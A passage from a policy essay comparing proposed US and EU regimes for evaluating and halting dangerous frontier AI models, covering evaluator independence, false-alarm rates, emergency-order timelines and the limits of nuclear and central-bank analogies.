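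METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Any agency might face the same limit, since METR had this doubt even after seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. In the terms of Epstein and O'Halloran's model, the experts remove only part of the uncertainty, and nobody knows how much. Their reassurance will also lose value as AI models improve, because it depended on the models' limited abilities.

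When dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test is hard to act on. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and evaluators catch 80 per cent of those but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. For every 100 models tested, they would raise about 11 alarms, and fewer than 2 would be correct. Acting on every alarm might still be right if a disaster were bad enough, but after several false alarms, officials would be tempted to ignore the next one.

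Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay them as long as this did not affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. In the policy framework behind the draft, published in June, Anthropic (2026) recognises the danger that companies will shop for a lenient evaluator and suggests a common industry fund, waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs at a developer, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would probably help most, because evaluators could not then win business by being lenient.

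The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing and an annual report by government auditors on evaluators' independence. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a permanent evaluator, so a smaller company could train a dangerous model without one.

| Proposal | Is the goal measurable? | Is it agreed? | Do the experts know enough? | Are they free of the industry? | Can an assembly reverse them? |
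|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Regulatory Commission | Not yet defined | On avoiding catastrophe, but not on how much risk to accept | It would have to recruit them | Uncertain, especially if companies fund it | Congress, by a law the president can veto |
| FRONTIER Act | The harm is, but the risk is a forecast | As above | Doubtful, given METR's findings | Partly, since developers hire the evaluators | Congress, by a law the president can veto |
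| Senate draft | Unclear without a text | The senators still disagree on the government's powers | Depends on who runs the tests | Unsettled | Congress, by a law the president can veto |
| Anthropic's draft bill | As in the FRONTIER Act | Reporters noted that the threshold is high | Doubtful, and the judge would rely on others' evidence | Partly, and a developer wrote the bill | Congress, by a law the president can veto |
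| EU scientific panel | Only in general terms | Parliament and the Council adopted the law | Doubtful, and dependent on access to models | The law requires independence from developers | Parliament and the Council, by amending the AI Act |
| FTC statement on state laws | No accepted measure of accuracy covers every output | No, several states disagree | No sign of special knowledge | The statement would ease developers' duties | Congress can, but the states it overrules cannot |

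### A model judged dangerous on Monday

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday, its outside evaluator concludes that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon and that the model's safeguards fail too often. The company disagrees and still intends to release the model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator has until Thursday to inform the secretary of commerce, who might then have a single day to decide. The secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, without warning the company if there is no time. That order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 more days, so the model could stay off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to make a new case. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

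Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator until Thursday, but the department then has to persuade a judge. Federal judges sometimes issue emergency orders within a day, but this one would have to weigh a technical dispute, much of it secret, between the government's experts and the company's. If the judge took a week, customers might have had the model for most of that time. Anthropic's June framework offered a way to avoid this delay by letting an agency act provisionally and cancelling its order if a court does not uphold it within a set period.

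Sunstein sets no deadlines, but his commission could in principle vote the day it heard from the evaluator. Suppose three members want to stop the model and two do not. A president who wants it released could dismiss one of the three before the vote, leaving a tie, and the commission's ability to act quickly would be of little use.

| Design | Shortest likely time to stop the model | Who answers for wrongly stopping it | Who answers for wrongly letting it out |
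|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary's order (FRONTIER Act) | A day after the evaluator reports | The secretary, and through him the president | The same, if the evaluator reported in time |
| Judge's order (Anthropic's draft) | One day to a week or more after the evaluator reports | The department that asked, since voters cannot remove the judge | Department, judge and evaluator can each blame the others |
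| Commission's order (AI Regulatory Commission) | A day after the evaluator reports, if a majority agrees | The commissioners, and the president who can dismiss them | The same |

Timing matters most when a release is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but once people have downloaded a model, no order can retrieve the copies. A statute could therefore require a short automatic delay after an adverse report for downloadable models only, and let a judge decide whether to delay others.

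Wrongly delaying a model is a more visible mistake than wrongly releasing one. If a delay costs the company $10 million a day, a provisional order that runs its full length costs it $450 million, and its lawyers will point this out. The patients or businesses that would have gained from the model may never know. If officials release a dangerous model, months may pass before anything happens, and investigators may then struggle to show that the model contributed. The judge's design protects a company well against a careless official, but it makes it hardest to identify who failed the public.

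### The case for an insulated body

Governments and companies both have a commitment problem with AI. They can easily promise in advance to stop at a dangerous level of capability, but the promise is harder to keep once the model exists, because the company has spent the money, rivals are close behind and the government wants the growth. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its best models in September "at a real competitive cost". Few companies will do this repeatedly unless somebody can hold their rivals to the same limit.

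The June order also shows why companies might want protection from politicians. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon and had won a preliminary ruling in March. The Commerce Department may have acted only because of the faulty guardrails, but outsiders had no published finding to check this against. A body whose members served fixed terms and had to give reasons would be easier to believe, whether it stopped a model or cleared it.

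A body insulated from political control could run tests, assign evaluators and publish what they found, but it would have a weak claim to decide how much risk the public should bear. Tucker's tests leave that kind of choice to elected politicians. The constitutional obstacle to insulating such a body is serious, though Congress could still protect the testing staff through civil service law, unless the courts extend *Slaughter* to them.

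### The case for keeping decisions with legislatures

Legislatures acted first on the most dangerous AI models. California and New York passed safety laws for them before Congress did, and Anthropic bases its definition of a catastrophe on California's. When experts know little, a legislature gives up less expertise by writing the rule itself. It can also correct a bad rule without having to prove that an agency exceeded its powers.

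*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December 2026 at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the states' role in regulating AI. He called the states "laboratories of democracy" and would have them handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His own bill would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it this year, and it is due to return next session.

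Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, answered that conflicting state laws burden companies, especially small ones. Some laws require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. This burden is real, but it is a stronger reason for Congress to set uniform rules than for an agency to pre-empt state laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to adopt the strongest protections the states have found. He also doubted that existing federal agencies have the expertise or coordination to oversee AI.

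No legislature could have held a considered vote between Monday and Friday. But it could set the threshold in advance and decide what happens when an emergency order runs out. A deadlock in Congress would release the model if the order lapses unless extended, but keep it off the market if the order continues unless cancelled. Deadlocks among EU governments likewise settle the outcome for glyphosate, by keeping it on the market. Congress would have to decide whether it is worse to wrongly release a model or wrongly withhold one, and it is well placed to make that value judgment.

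### Where the nuclear and central bank comparisons mislead

AI oversight is less like nuclear regulation than Sunstein implies when he opens his proposal by pointing out that the United States has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A reactor takes years to build, stays in one place and cannot be copied, and inspectors can measure the radiation dose at its fence. An AI model can move between countries in minutes, and it may do harm inside the company that developed it before anyone outside has used it, which is why the FRONTIER Act also covers internal use. The NRC's review of TerraPower's permit took 18 months, which counted as fast, while Anthropic's framework calls for a new risk report every six months, and more often if progress speeds up.

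American reactors have also run for about 5,000 reactor-years, which is still too short a record to show which kind of regulator prevents meltdowns. The leading AI models have each existed for only months, and each differs from the last. A regulator that cleared ten of them without an accident would have learned little about the eleventh. The siting disputes offer even less guidance. Eurajoki could accept a repository in return for jobs and taxes, but the risk from a model that anyone can use isn't confined to one town, so a regulator has no particular community to ask for consent.

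The comparison with central banks is misleading for different reasons. A central bank that sets interest rates too high can cut them at its next meeting, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. The evidence for independent central banks also rests mostly on decades of inflation figures. Nobody has a comparable series for AI catastrophes, and a low number of disasters so far would be consistent with good oversight, weak models or luck. A central bank also sets its own interest rate, whereas an AI regulator has to find out what private companies are doing and make them stop if it is dangerous.

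Some parts of the nuclear record do apply to AI. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and judged their safety. The Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, would have a similar double role under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. Japan's regulator knew less than the companies it supervised and asked them to draft its reasons for inaction. An AI agency could end up in the same position if its evaluators get their pay, access and much of their data from developers, even if its leaders are well protected from dismissal.
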